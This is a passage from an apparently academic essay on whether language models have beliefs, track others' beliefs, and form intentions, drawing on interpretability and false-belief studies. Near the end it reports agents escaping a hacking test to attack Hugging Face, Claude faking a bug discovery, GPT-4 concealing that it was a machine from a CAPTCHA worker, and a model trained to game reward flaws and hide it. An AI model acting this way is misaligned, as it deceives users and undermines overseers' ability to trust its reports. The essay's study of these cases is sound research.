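These models are stubborn, whereas those in Sokol and colleagues' study were too compliant. Claude's objections to the falsehoods were often good, and a rational believer would have given them some weight. But people also keep beliefs despite good arguments against them, and we call them dogmatic without denying that they have beliefs. The implanted facts are among the best evidence that a language model can have a lasting state that affects its advice, its calculations and what it says in an argument.

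### The weights, the conversation or the persona

So far "the model" has meant whatever produces the answers, but that could be several things. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), and Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the mind?* (2026), are among those who ask which of these things would have the beliefs. Chalmers's neutral term "quasi-belief" lets us ask this before settling whether the states are beliefs in the full sense. Smolin and Wilder list three candidates from this literature: the model as a set of weights, a single instance with a particular text in its context, and something in between, such as the model while it has a certain persona.

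Implanted facts are evidence that the weights are the believer. The training changed only the weights, and afterwards the false baking temperature appeared in conversations that had no text in common. But the same weights produced a Gemini that said it was Gemini and one that said it was Qwen. If the weights are the believer, we have to say either that they believe both things or that they have no belief about the matter, only a tendency to form one when a prompt supplies the information.

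In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) produced a clear case of such a tendency. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about up to 10,000 falsehoods, with each document's falsehood stated in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a new falsehood in the same place and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 falsehoods and 86% after 10,000.

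The original model often went along with the falsehood too, but almost always stated its source. Its middle layers also contained signals associated with words such as "false" and "wrong", and these signals were much weaker in the trained model. The new states were less robust than facts implanted one at a time, and gave way more often when a user pushed back. While they last, though, they belong most naturally to the conversation, because the weights contain only a general tendency to accept whatever appears in the marked place. A conversation with a different fact there would have a different quasi-belief.

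Smolin and Wilder measured how much a quasi-belief depends on the conversation. They asked a model five times to reason about a case, such as whether a player was a werewolf, without giving a probability. They then continued each of the five passages of reasoning five separate times, asking for a probability each time. If the passages make no difference, answers that follow the same passage should be no more alike than answers that follow different ones.

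Here is a smaller version with two passages and two answers after each:

- after passage A: 0.2 and 0.4, with an average of 0.3
- after passage B: 0.4 and 0.6, with an average of 0.5

The overall average is 0.4. Each passage's average is 0.1 away from it, so the variance between passages is 0.1² = 0.01. Each answer is also 0.1 away from its own passage's average, so the variance within passages is 0.01 too. Differences between passages therefore account for half of the total variance.

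The actual figure was typically about half that for both Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. So a model can form different views of the same player depending on how its reasoning happens to go, and each view affects what follows in that conversation. When a person thinks about a question twice and reaches different answers, the second usually replaces the first, but two branches of a conversation can continue side by side with different estimates, and nothing in either branch has to reconcile them.

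The calculation covers only differences between answers about the same case, so we can't conclude from it that half of each belief belongs to the conversation and half to the weights. It leaves out everything the answers have in common, such as a shared view that one player is far more suspicious than another. Smolin and Wilder also used the answers from one branch to predict those from another. These predictions were usually less accurate than predictions within a branch, but still better than chance, so the branches had a good deal in common.

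A persona can last longer than one conversation, as the character of a helpful assistant does, or disappear in the middle of one, as the secret agent did. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, proposed checking whether a persona is consistent by scoring a trait, such as truthfulness, over many answers. They call the trait stationary if it stays the same as a conversation continues, and reflective if it mirrors the model's own earlier answers. In their tests on models of GPT-4's generation and earlier, truthfulness was stationary in some contexts and reflective in others. We learn little about any persona from false answers that a model gives only because the conversation already contains some. A character is a better candidate for the believer if the model gives the same false answers whenever it plays that character, whatever came before.

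The believer may differ from one proposition to another. A model will affirm that Paris is the capital of France in nearly any conversation and as nearly any character, so we can attribute that belief to the weights. An estimate that depends on one passage of reasoning belongs to one conversation. In Allan Brooks's case, we could have asked the same version of ChatGPT about his mathematics in new conversations. If ChatGPT had rejected it there, any belief in his discovery would have belonged either to his conversation or to the enthusiastic collaborator that ChatGPT had become in it. To find out which, we could have had the same collaborator assess a different amateur's theory.

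## Can models represent what someone else believes?

Whatever the believer was in Brooks's conversation, it could have persuaded him on purpose only if it kept track of what he believed, including his mistakes, without confusing his beliefs with the facts. Psychologists have tested this ability in children since 1983, when Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task. In their story, Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves it to a green cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi thinks the chocolate is when he comes back, and the right answer is the blue cupboard.

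### Maxi's belief in logic

We can derive this answer using the cognitive calculus operators P (perceives) and B (believes). Maxi puts the chocolate away at time 1 and comes back at time 3.

1. P(maxi, 1, in(chocolate, blue, 1)): Maxi sees the chocolate in the blue cupboard.
2. B(maxi, 3, in(chocolate, blue, 1)): he still believes that it was there at time 1. This follows from line 1 by the calculus's rule for perception.
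3. B(maxi, 3, ¬moved(chocolate)): he believes that nobody has moved it.
4. B(maxi, 3, in(chocolate, blue, 3)): he believes that it is there now. This follows from lines 2 and 3 if he also believes that things stay put unless someone moves them.

In fact the chocolate is in the green cupboard at time 3, but this doesn't contradict line 4, because beliefs can be false.

Failing to see a move is not the same as believing that there was none, so line 3 also needs the rule that people assume nothing has changed until they learn otherwise. If Maxi had watched the move through a window, that rule would not apply, and we would conclude that he believes the chocolate is in the green cupboard. So anyone who understands the task should change their answer when the story changes what Maxi saw.

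### Results on the false-belief task

Early results on language models looked impressive until researchers made changes of this kind. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Kosinski, who wrote forty new tasks so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. A year earlier, Ullman had altered a standard story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. He made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original version and failed the altered one. As a text-only model, it had never seen a transparent bag, which might excuse the failure, but it could have learned from text that people can see through one.

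*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, with or without the first character present. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave the two locations as the next word. Only 14 of the models were reliably sensitive to what the first character had seen. On average, the models chose the right location 56.4% of the time, and the best models did so 74.5% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 82.7%.

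Both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief when the passage ended "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was well within the range seen in the models, so people could have picked it up from patterns in language. No model matched people's sensitivity to what the character had seen.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested models on short stories in which two people paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. Larger models generally did better, though the largest in the study had only about 32 billion parameters. Models with 3 billion parameters were unreliable, partly because they tended to repeat the last colour mentioned. Three models with 7 billion parameters answered correctly regardless of the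 order in which the colours were mentioned, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes on 60 items each.

### When facts and beliefs interfere

A persuader needs to represent the beliefs of the person it is talking to, not just those of characters in a story. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13 tasks that test whether models can separate what is true from what someone believes or knows. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, but models answered "no" more often when X was false.

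Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave this task to ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They used 500 true and 500 false statements, and also tested 17 other expressions in place of "believe". On average, accuracy with "I believe" was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The difference was 49 points with "I am certain" and 50 with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

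Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable. Many philosophers hold that nobody can remember that X unless X is true, so "no" is a defensible answer to someone who claims to remember a falsehood. But people can be certain of falsehoods, so this doesn't explain the result for "I am certain".

Nguyen and Salim think the models were instead answering whether X is true. In 43% of sampled passages from the models' written reasoning, the models mainly checked the facts. When X was false, models that did this answered correctly 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false statements was 48%. It rose to 81% when the researchers told the models not to check facts, and fell to 37% when they told them to do so.

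This suggests that the models had the information about the user's belief but didn't use it. The right answer in this task is always yes, though, so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. Nguyen and Salim ruled this out in a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, in which they reduced the attention the model paid to X while it answered. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, and when asked whether X was true, it still correctly answered no to 80% of the false statements, down from 83%. The other nine models showed little or no consistent benefit, and the study included no closed frontier models.

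A model could also make the opposite mistake and let a reported belief change its own answer about the facts. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 3,462 false claims in 19 forms, giving 65,778 items. They ran 18 models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters and analysed 16, leaving out two that knew too few of the facts. For example, a model might read "My brother believes the capital of France is London" and then be asked whether the capital was Paris and whether it was London. They measured how often each model followed the false claim, including only facts that the model got right without it.

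Belief reports were among the least persuasive forms, along with counterfactuals, questions and claims hedged with "might". Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive, as were appeals to authority and sentences in the tone people use with children. We should expect roughly this result from a system that separates beliefs from facts, since one person's opinion is weak evidence about France. But a ranking doesn't show how often each form misled the models, and belief reports may still have done so quite often. A system that gave less weight to any indirect claim would also produce this ranking, without representing the person's belief.

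### How a model looks up what a character saw

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, linear probes on the attention heads could separately read what the protagonist believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe. Changing these representations substantially changed the models' performance on such tasks. The "self" in the title is this all-knowing reader, so, as with the statements about Frodo, the probe for "self" may have found what was true in the story rather than what the model believed.

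Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The model finds the answer in four steps:

1. It tags each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
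2. It copies the tags for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", and the tags for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". These copies work as addresses.
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them to the address at "coffee" and brings back the tag "second drink".
4. It uses this tag to find the second drink in the story, and outputs "coffee".

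Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. The tags resemble the binding IDs that link Greg to Italy, but they record the order in which things appear. If the question is what Bob believes about the cup, the tags for Bob and the cup match neither address, and the correct output is "unknown".

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla and her cup came first and the cup contained tea. They copied the vector for the last token of that prompt to the same place in the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector contained the answer itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That answer is correct in neither story, but it is what we should expect if the vector at that stage meant only "the first drink". The same thing happened in all 80 cases, each using a story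 the model had originally answered correctly.

Another lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The model seems to attach a tag to this sentence and use it to retrieve information about Carla when the question is about Bob. The researchers ran the model on a story in which Bob couldn't see Carla and replaced some of its activations with those from a story in which he could. Replacing activations only at the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink in layers 10 to 23. Replacing them only at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the researchers had to replace both, as we would expect if the model was matching one copy of the tag with the other. They could only guess that the model was retrieving Carla's position in the order of characters.

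These experiments test how models represent ignorance more than how they represent false beliefs, because each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence of similar mechanisms when they tested another set of stories that did include false beliefs.

### Separating the belief from the fact

Steele and colleagues studied the conflict between belief and fact using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for the parts of the activations that made models answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup, and found two parts with different functions.

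One part of the activations, called the value slot, holds a colour. Changing the slot to alter the model's answer about Anna's belief had nearly as much effect on its answer about the real cup, so the slot does not mark a colour as believed or real. The other part, called a router, acts at the question and selects whose colour the model will report. To test it, the researchers copied the router from a text about someone's belief that a different object was a third colour. The model's answer changed from red, the cup's real colour, to blue, the colour Anna believed it was, and was never the third colour. The copied router made the model answer from the belief but did not carry the content of the belief. There was a separate router for reality, and using the wrong one had little effect.

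Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero, so the model relied on the router. A probe could perfectly tell whether a colour word belonged to the belief clause or the reality clause, but the model did not use the value slot at that word to choose between them.

The slot works the same way whether the text states Anna's belief or the model must infer it from what she saw. When Qwen2.5-7B had to infer the belief, changing which painter the observer saw changed the answer 99% of the time. So, at least for painted cups, the model was following something like the calculus's rule that people believe what they perceive.

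Several of these were base models, trained only to predict text. *Mechanist* (2026) also reports that attention heads for personal and attributed beliefs form during Pythia-1B's pre-training. These findings are evidence against the argument that models cannot represent people's states of mind because their training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Representing Anna's belief still requires less than representing a user's, since the model can read in the text what Anna believes or saw, but a model trying to persuade a user often has to guess what the user believes.

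### Logic and vectors on the same sentences

Konolige's deduction model and Clark's lying machine both store different agents' beliefs separately. Steele and colleagues found no separate store in the models, which reread the colour from the text when a question required it. The router determined which colour they reported. This method still keeps beliefs apart in short passages, but it is more fragile than separate storage, because the fact-checking errors on KaBLE are what we might expect from a system that picks the wrong one of two available answers. The evidence also makes it hard to maintain Clark and Bringsjord's claim that turning a sentence into vectors irreversibly destroys its propositional content, since Carla, the cup and the coffee remain linked and the model can retrieve the right drink when a question requires it.

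Nested beliefs are easier to represent in logic, where B(anna, B(ben, blue(cup))) is built in the same way as B(ben, blue(cup)). Steele and colleagues tested language models on a story in which Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. When asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer in only 28% of cases, but in 94% when the story mentioned just one colour, which the model could copy. In larger models, nested beliefs seemed to use the same value slot as simple beliefs but a separate router, although each of these results comes from a single model. If each level needs its own router, a model might handle two levels and fail at four, whereas logical formulas can be nested to any depth.

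*Mind the Perspective* (2026) found that models answered questions about nested beliefs better when a program had them construct one character's perspective inside another's, step by step. This suggests that models don't reliably construct nested perspectives by themselves. Persuasion may require only a belief about what the hearer believes, but a liar who wants to seem sincere also has to consider what the hearer thinks the liar believes.

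There is little evidence on opacity. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tested it directly on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, both already old. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true when "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, if she doesn't know that he was the first. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are either both true or both false, whatever he knows. Probes distinguished the two kinds of pair perfectly, but they could do so just by detecting verbs such as "wants". When every sentence contained both kinds of clause, so that detecting the verbs no longer helped, accuracy fell to 50% and 51%, no better than guessing.

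There seems to be no systematic test of this kind on current models. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) gives an informal example, in which a model inferred from "Mary taught her brother that 7 + 9 = 16" that she had taught him that 7 + 9 = √256. The paper claims that neural networks can't avoid such errors, because they deal with what expressions refer to, not how they present it. That doesn't follow, since a network can have different vectors for "16" and "√256". A good test would use invented names, because the training data of any model trained on the internet includes the Lois Lane example. It would also have to check that the model substitutes one name for the other where this is valid, as it is in statements about Superman's weight.

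Closure under inference is also a weakness of logic. Hintikka's definition makes Maxi believe every consequence of his beliefs, so it can't help a persuader who wants to know what Maxi has overlooked. Language models can make a different mistake. In an example from *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024), Devon knows that if Olga is a client, then she is a student, written K(devon, client(olga) → student(olga)). The models concluded that Devon knows Olga is a student. That conclusion also requires K(devon, client(olga)), but the example gave no grounds for thinking Devon knew Olga was a client.

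One informal example doesn't show how often models do this. A persuader needs to predict which conclusions a particular hearer will draw and which she will miss. Konolige's model can represent her limits, but someone has to find out which inference rules she lacks. A language model might have learned from human writing which inferences people tend to miss. To test that, we would have to compare its predictions with the conclusions real people drew from the same premises.

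## Do models have intentions?

A model would need an intention to try to change a hearer's mind, even if it could already predict which premises she accepts and which conclusions she would miss. Some philosophers have hoped to explain intention as a combination of belief and desire. On this view, Nora intends to see a film if she wants to see it and believes she will. Michael Bratman argued in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that this account leaves out commitment.

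Suppose two cinemas, the Rex and the Odeon, are showing films that Nora would enjoy equally. Her beliefs and desires favour neither. Once she settles on the Rex, she may still want to see the other film just as much, but she treats the question as closed. She looks up buses to the Rex, turns down a friend who wants to meet across town at eight, and doesn't keep comparing the films, though she would reconsider if she heard that the Rex had flooded.

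Bratman calls such plans partial, because Nora can decide on the Rex now and choose her bus and seat later. Partial plans suit people, who have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Plans also have to be consistent, so Nora can't rationally intend to be in both cinemas at eight, though she can want to be.

We therefore can't tell whether a model has intentions only from what it tends to bring about. We also need to know whether it settles on a course of action, whether that decision constrains what it does next, and whether it changes course for the right reasons.

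### Commitment in logic and in software

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned part of this account into logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). The cognitive calculi have a separate operator for intention, but Cohen and Levesque build intention out of belief and goals. Let B_a p mean that a believes p, and let G_a p mean that p is true in every future that a is aiming for. Then a has a persistent goal that p if:

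1. B_a ¬p: a believes that p is not true yet.
2. G_a (later p): p becomes true in every future that a is aiming for.
3. Condition 2 continues to hold at least until a believes that p is true or that it never will be.

If Nora's goal is to see the film at the Rex, she can drop it after she has seen the film, or when she hears that the Rex has burned down, but not on a whim. To carry out an intention to act, she must also do the action knowingly. Someone who intends to ring a doorbell but trips and rings it by falling against it has not carried out her intention.

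Cohen and Levesque call an agent with this kind of goal fanatical, because she keeps it even when her reason for it no longer holds. If Nora is going only to keep a friend company, she should drop the plan when the friend falls ill. Cohen and Levesque therefore add a kind of goal that depends on a reason, q, and that the agent can drop once she believes q is false.

Persistence also helps separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may expect it to hurt, so every future she aims for includes pain. Condition 2 alone would make the pain one of her goals. But if the dentist offers an effective anaesthetic, she stops expecting pain and doesn't look for another way to feel it.

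Programmers have built similar commitments into belief-desire-intention software, or BDI software, which *Agents and Philosophy*, an online survey, traces to Bratman's work. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described such a system in 1995. In outline, the program repeats these steps:

1. Update the stored beliefs with any new information.
2. Find plans that would serve the stored desires.
3. Choose among them and add the chosen plans to a list of intentions.
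4. Carry out the next step of an intention.
5. Delete any intention that has succeeded or become impossible.

If a program keeps a list of what it intends to do, we can learn its intentions, at least in a functional sense, by reading the list. A language model has no such list, so researchers have looked for states in its activations that serve the same function.

### Planning a word

The simplest thing a model could intend is to write a particular word. In 2025, Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its line ended in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the line's first word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

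Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeated this kind of test on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in activation space that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. At the start of the line after "The soldier marched into the night", the lens detected "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead.

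The change from "coming" to "morning" matters more than the change of rhyme. If the state for "fight" had affected only the last word, the model would have written "coming light". Instead, it chose an earlier word to suit the ending. The state is more than a forecast of how the line will end, because the model uses it to make the line end that way. When the line and the state don't match, the model changes the line, which is the direction of fit that distinguishes intentions from beliefs.

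The state also resembles Nora's choice of cinema, since either rhyme would have completed the couplet. But the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been keeping both words as candidates rather than committing to one. Even if it had committed to one, the plan would have lasted only a line, but it could still have been an intention, because people also form intentions that last a few seconds, such as the intention to finish a sentence.

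Other plans are more abstract. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to repeat or switch that choice by writing one letter. The lens detected words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When they swapped these states, the model's choice changed from A to B or from B to A. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that language models look ahead when they plan moves in text-based games.

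Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence that models can report states of this kind. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens detected "soccer" just before the answer, and when they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, Claude said that it had thought of rugby. Across 14 categories, swapping directions in this way put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split the model's fuller representation of each item into the part that the lens directions could express and the rest. Swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the rest in only 5%, although the rest accounted for over 90% of the variation in the representation.

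Models can put into words the same kind of state that holds a planned rhyme. A model may therefore be able to report its plans, although naming a sport isn't reporting a plan. To test this, we could replace the planned rhyme inside the model with another word, interrupt the model halfway through the couplet, ask which rhyme it has in mind, and see whether it names the replacement.

### Words the model disowns

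People usually know whether they meant to say something. Researchers can test whether models can also tell what they meant to say by using prefilling, which means writing part of a model's reply for it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) combined prefilling with concept injection, a form of steering that adds the vector for a known concept.

In one test, researchers prefilled a model's reply with "bread", which made no sense in the conversation. In its next turn, the model said the word had been an accident. When the researchers reran the conversation and injected the vector for "bread" before the prefilled reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly.

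When a model generates a reply, attention draws on activation vectors from earlier in the conversation. If a state before "bread" represented bread, that information is still available when someone later asks whether the model meant to say it. This explains what puzzled one reader in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, who had thought that a model generates each reply separately. Attention could also preserve a plan from one turn to the next, even if the model never wrote it down.

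The result is good evidence that the model's answer doesn't depend only on whether the word fits the conversation, since the text was the same both times. It is weaker evidence of an intention, because the injected vector represented bread, not a decision to say "bread", and a person can have bread in mind without meaning to mention it. When a word is already represented internally, the model seems to infer that it meant to say it. The injection also led the model to say it had meant a word that it had not chosen. Lindsey says that this kind of self-knowledge is highly unreliable in current models.

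Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then prefilled its reply with the option it had rejected. The lens detected a strong "BUT" immediately after the prefilled choice, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. In most of the rest, it just ended its reply. When the prefilled text was a factual error or gave someone else a preference that obviously didn't suit them, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

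People do something similar. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. So the model's behaviour doesn't show that it has no intentions, but it does make it harder to infer commitment from what a model writes. Claude stuck to "Option B" although a researcher had written it, so a model may keep to a choice because it is already in the text, regardless of who made it.

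### Referring and being understood

A speaker may also intend a word to stand for something. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) separates two questions about intent: whether a model's words come from an internal representation of what it is going to say, and whether the model is trying to achieve something by saying it. The paper claims that a language model's essential function is to convert internal states into language, and that models probably do some implicit planning, but in 2022 there was little evidence about the mechanism.

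Gurnee and colleagues now provide better evidence on the first question. They asked a model, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The lens detected the English words "big" and "bigger" before the model gave the Chinese word for "big". When they replaced these with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". So the model chose its word to express content that it also represented in English. This comes close to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's condition for Sita and her "bat", that her concept explains her choice of word.

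Referring to a particular thing requires more. For "Driftwood" to refer to one fault in one company's software, the coding agent that coined the name needs a state about that fault, and it must use the name because of that state. The Jacobian lens couldn't detect this, because it produces a list of single words and doesn't show how the concepts fit together. The tags that bind Greg to Italy are a more promising place to look.

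The philosopher Paul Grice described a more demanding intention in 1957. On his account, a speaker who tells a hearer that p has three connected intentions:

1. She intends the hearer to believe p.
2. She intends the hearer to recognise intention 1.
3. She intends this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for believing p.

In Grice's example of someone with only the first intention, a man leaves B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect B. He intends the detective to form a belief, but he has not told the detective anything, and the trick would fail if the detective recognised his intention. Unlike planting evidence, much persuasion is open in Grice's sense, as when a doctor urges a patient to stop smoking.

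No experiment described here tests whether a model has the second and third intentions, and the results on nested belief give some reason to doubt that it does. The second intention already involves several levels of nesting, because it concerns what the hearer believes about the speaker's intention. But Grice's account may be too demanding for people as well, since children talk to their parents long before they pass the false-belief task. Millière and Buckner report that Attah (2025) defends communicative intentions in language models along these lines, with a functionalist account that avoids Grice's more demanding assumptions.

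One sign that a speaker intends to be understood is that they correct a misunderstanding even when the misunderstanding does no harm. Suppose an agent asks a colleague to "check the bank", meaning a bank of servers, and the colleague phones the company's bank, which happens to have the information the agent needs. An agent that wanted only the information would carry on, but one that also intended the colleague to understand would have some reason to explain what it meant. Such an explanation would still be weak evidence on its own, because models are trained on many conversations in which people explain what they meant.

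### Goals that take many steps

Agents that work on a task for hours give us more chances to look for commitment. The Smallville characters described in *AI Wellbeing* are an early example. A character's plan for the day guided what it did, and GPT-3.5 could revise the plan if something unexpected happened. We can read these plans much as we can read the list of intentions in BDI software. Unlike BDI software, the system relied on a language model to interpret the plan, and nothing guaranteed that the model would follow it.

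Butlin (2025), as summarised by Millière and Buckner, counts a system as an agent if it is sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, meaning that it can learn to select actions because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent, integrated set of them through learning. Most language agents do not meet these further conditions because designers or users specify their goals.

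In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung divides agency into goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can have a lot of one and little of another. According to Millière and Buckner, Dung credits language models with goal-directedness but rates them low on direct effects, and low on autonomy because they wait for prompts. The low rating for direct effects fits a plain chatbot better than an agent that can run programs and send emails.

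Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether chatbots' output is stable enough that the best explanation for it is that they are pursuing goals. They think language models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of rich planning that goes with beliefs and desires, but they do not consider the evidence decisive.

Investigators sometimes have to judge a model's motives before philosophers agree on whether models have intentions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

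This attribution can be right or wrong even if the agents had no desires in Butlin's sense. An agent that wanted the answers would have no reason to continue once it had them, whereas one that wanted to understand the scorer would keep investigating how the scorer awarded marks. The two motives also require different precautions. But agents' written reasoning can misreport what produced their behaviour, so a conclusion about motive is stronger if it also predicts what they do when circumstances change.

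Investigators can also look for evidence of intentions with the Jacobian lens. In a test by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system. It failed, and decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens detected "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" on the word "add", before anything in its text suggested deception. "Fake" then stayed active while the model wavered between going ahead with this plan and making one more honest attempt.

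This looks like someone reconsidering a plan, but we can't identify the attitude from a single word. "Fake" could reflect an intention to fake the bug, a judgement that the bug would be a fake, or a worry about being caught. The model's actions can help us choose between these. If weakening the state made the model less likely to insert the bug, we would have better evidence that the state was part of the plan.

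### Borrowed goals and weak commitments

One objection is that all these goals belong to the person who wrote the prompt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a 2023 safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was. According to the paper, the case challenges some versions of the claim that language models can't form communicative intentions, but the apparent intention was "wholly determined in context by the human-given goal".

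The objection is stronger against desires than against intentions. An assistant whose manager tells her to book a venue may not care about the event, but she still forms intentions when she decides to phone the town hall first and keep the afternoon free for a visit. Bratman's account concerns what she does with the goal once she has adopted it, wherever it came from. Similarly, the testers gave GPT-4 the goal of getting past the CAPTCHA, but the model chose its own means, which included hiding that it was a machine.

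Training can also give a model a goal that no prompt mentions. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in how developers score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this from users. The lens detected the words "reward" and "bias" as the model began its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" It detected neither word in a model without this training. The goal therefore did not come from the user, and some representation of it was present in unrelated conversations. That representation could be information the model has about itself rather than the desire, but the model also added chocolate to recipes, which is evidence that it acted on the goal. A single implanted goal is still far from the integrated set of goals that Butlin requires.

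Another objection, from *Agents and Philosophy*, is that language models revise their plans opportunistically and lack stable commitments, though the paper cites no evidence for this. Constant revision would count against Bratman's kind of intention only if the model had no good reason to revise. Keeping to a plan wouldn't be enough for such an intention, since Claude kept to choices that a researcher had written for it.

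### What would show commitment

We could test for commitment by giving an agent a task in which the reasons for persisting and for changing course come apart. Suppose it has to organise a workshop. Two rooms are equally good, and it chooses the north room. The following results would be evidence of the kind of intention that Bratman describes:

- It arranges the catering and sends directions for the north room, without comparing the rooms again at every step.
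- It ignores a trivial advantage of the south room, but reconsiders if the north room turns out to be too small.
- If it learns that a colleague has already booked the north room for the workshop, it stops trying to book it. It also stops if the message is false, because what matters is what it believes.
- If the north room closes, it looks for another room instead of abandoning the workshop.
- If the workshop is cancelled, it drops the booking, even though the instruction to find a room is still in its prompt.
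- If it expected the booking to inconvenience another team and this doesn't happen, it does nothing to make it happen.

The third, fourth and fifth results correspond to Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal. The last result separates an intended outcome from a side effect, as in the dentist example.

A capable agent might produce all of these results by rereading its notes and working out the most sensible action each time. To rule this out, researchers would need to remove the choice of room from the notes and check whether the agent's activations still encoded it. They could then swap the north room for the south room in those activations, as Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light". If the catering order and the directions changed to match, the agent would have an unwritten plan that guided several later actions. Researchers could also write their own choice of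 room into the notes. An agent committed to its own decision should treat that entry differently from one it had written, at least when the entry conflicted with that decision.

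## What persuasion and sophistry require

An agent that books a room on purpose needs some commitment to booking it. But the requirements for changing someone's mind depend on whether we call it persuasion, lying, bullshit or sophistry.

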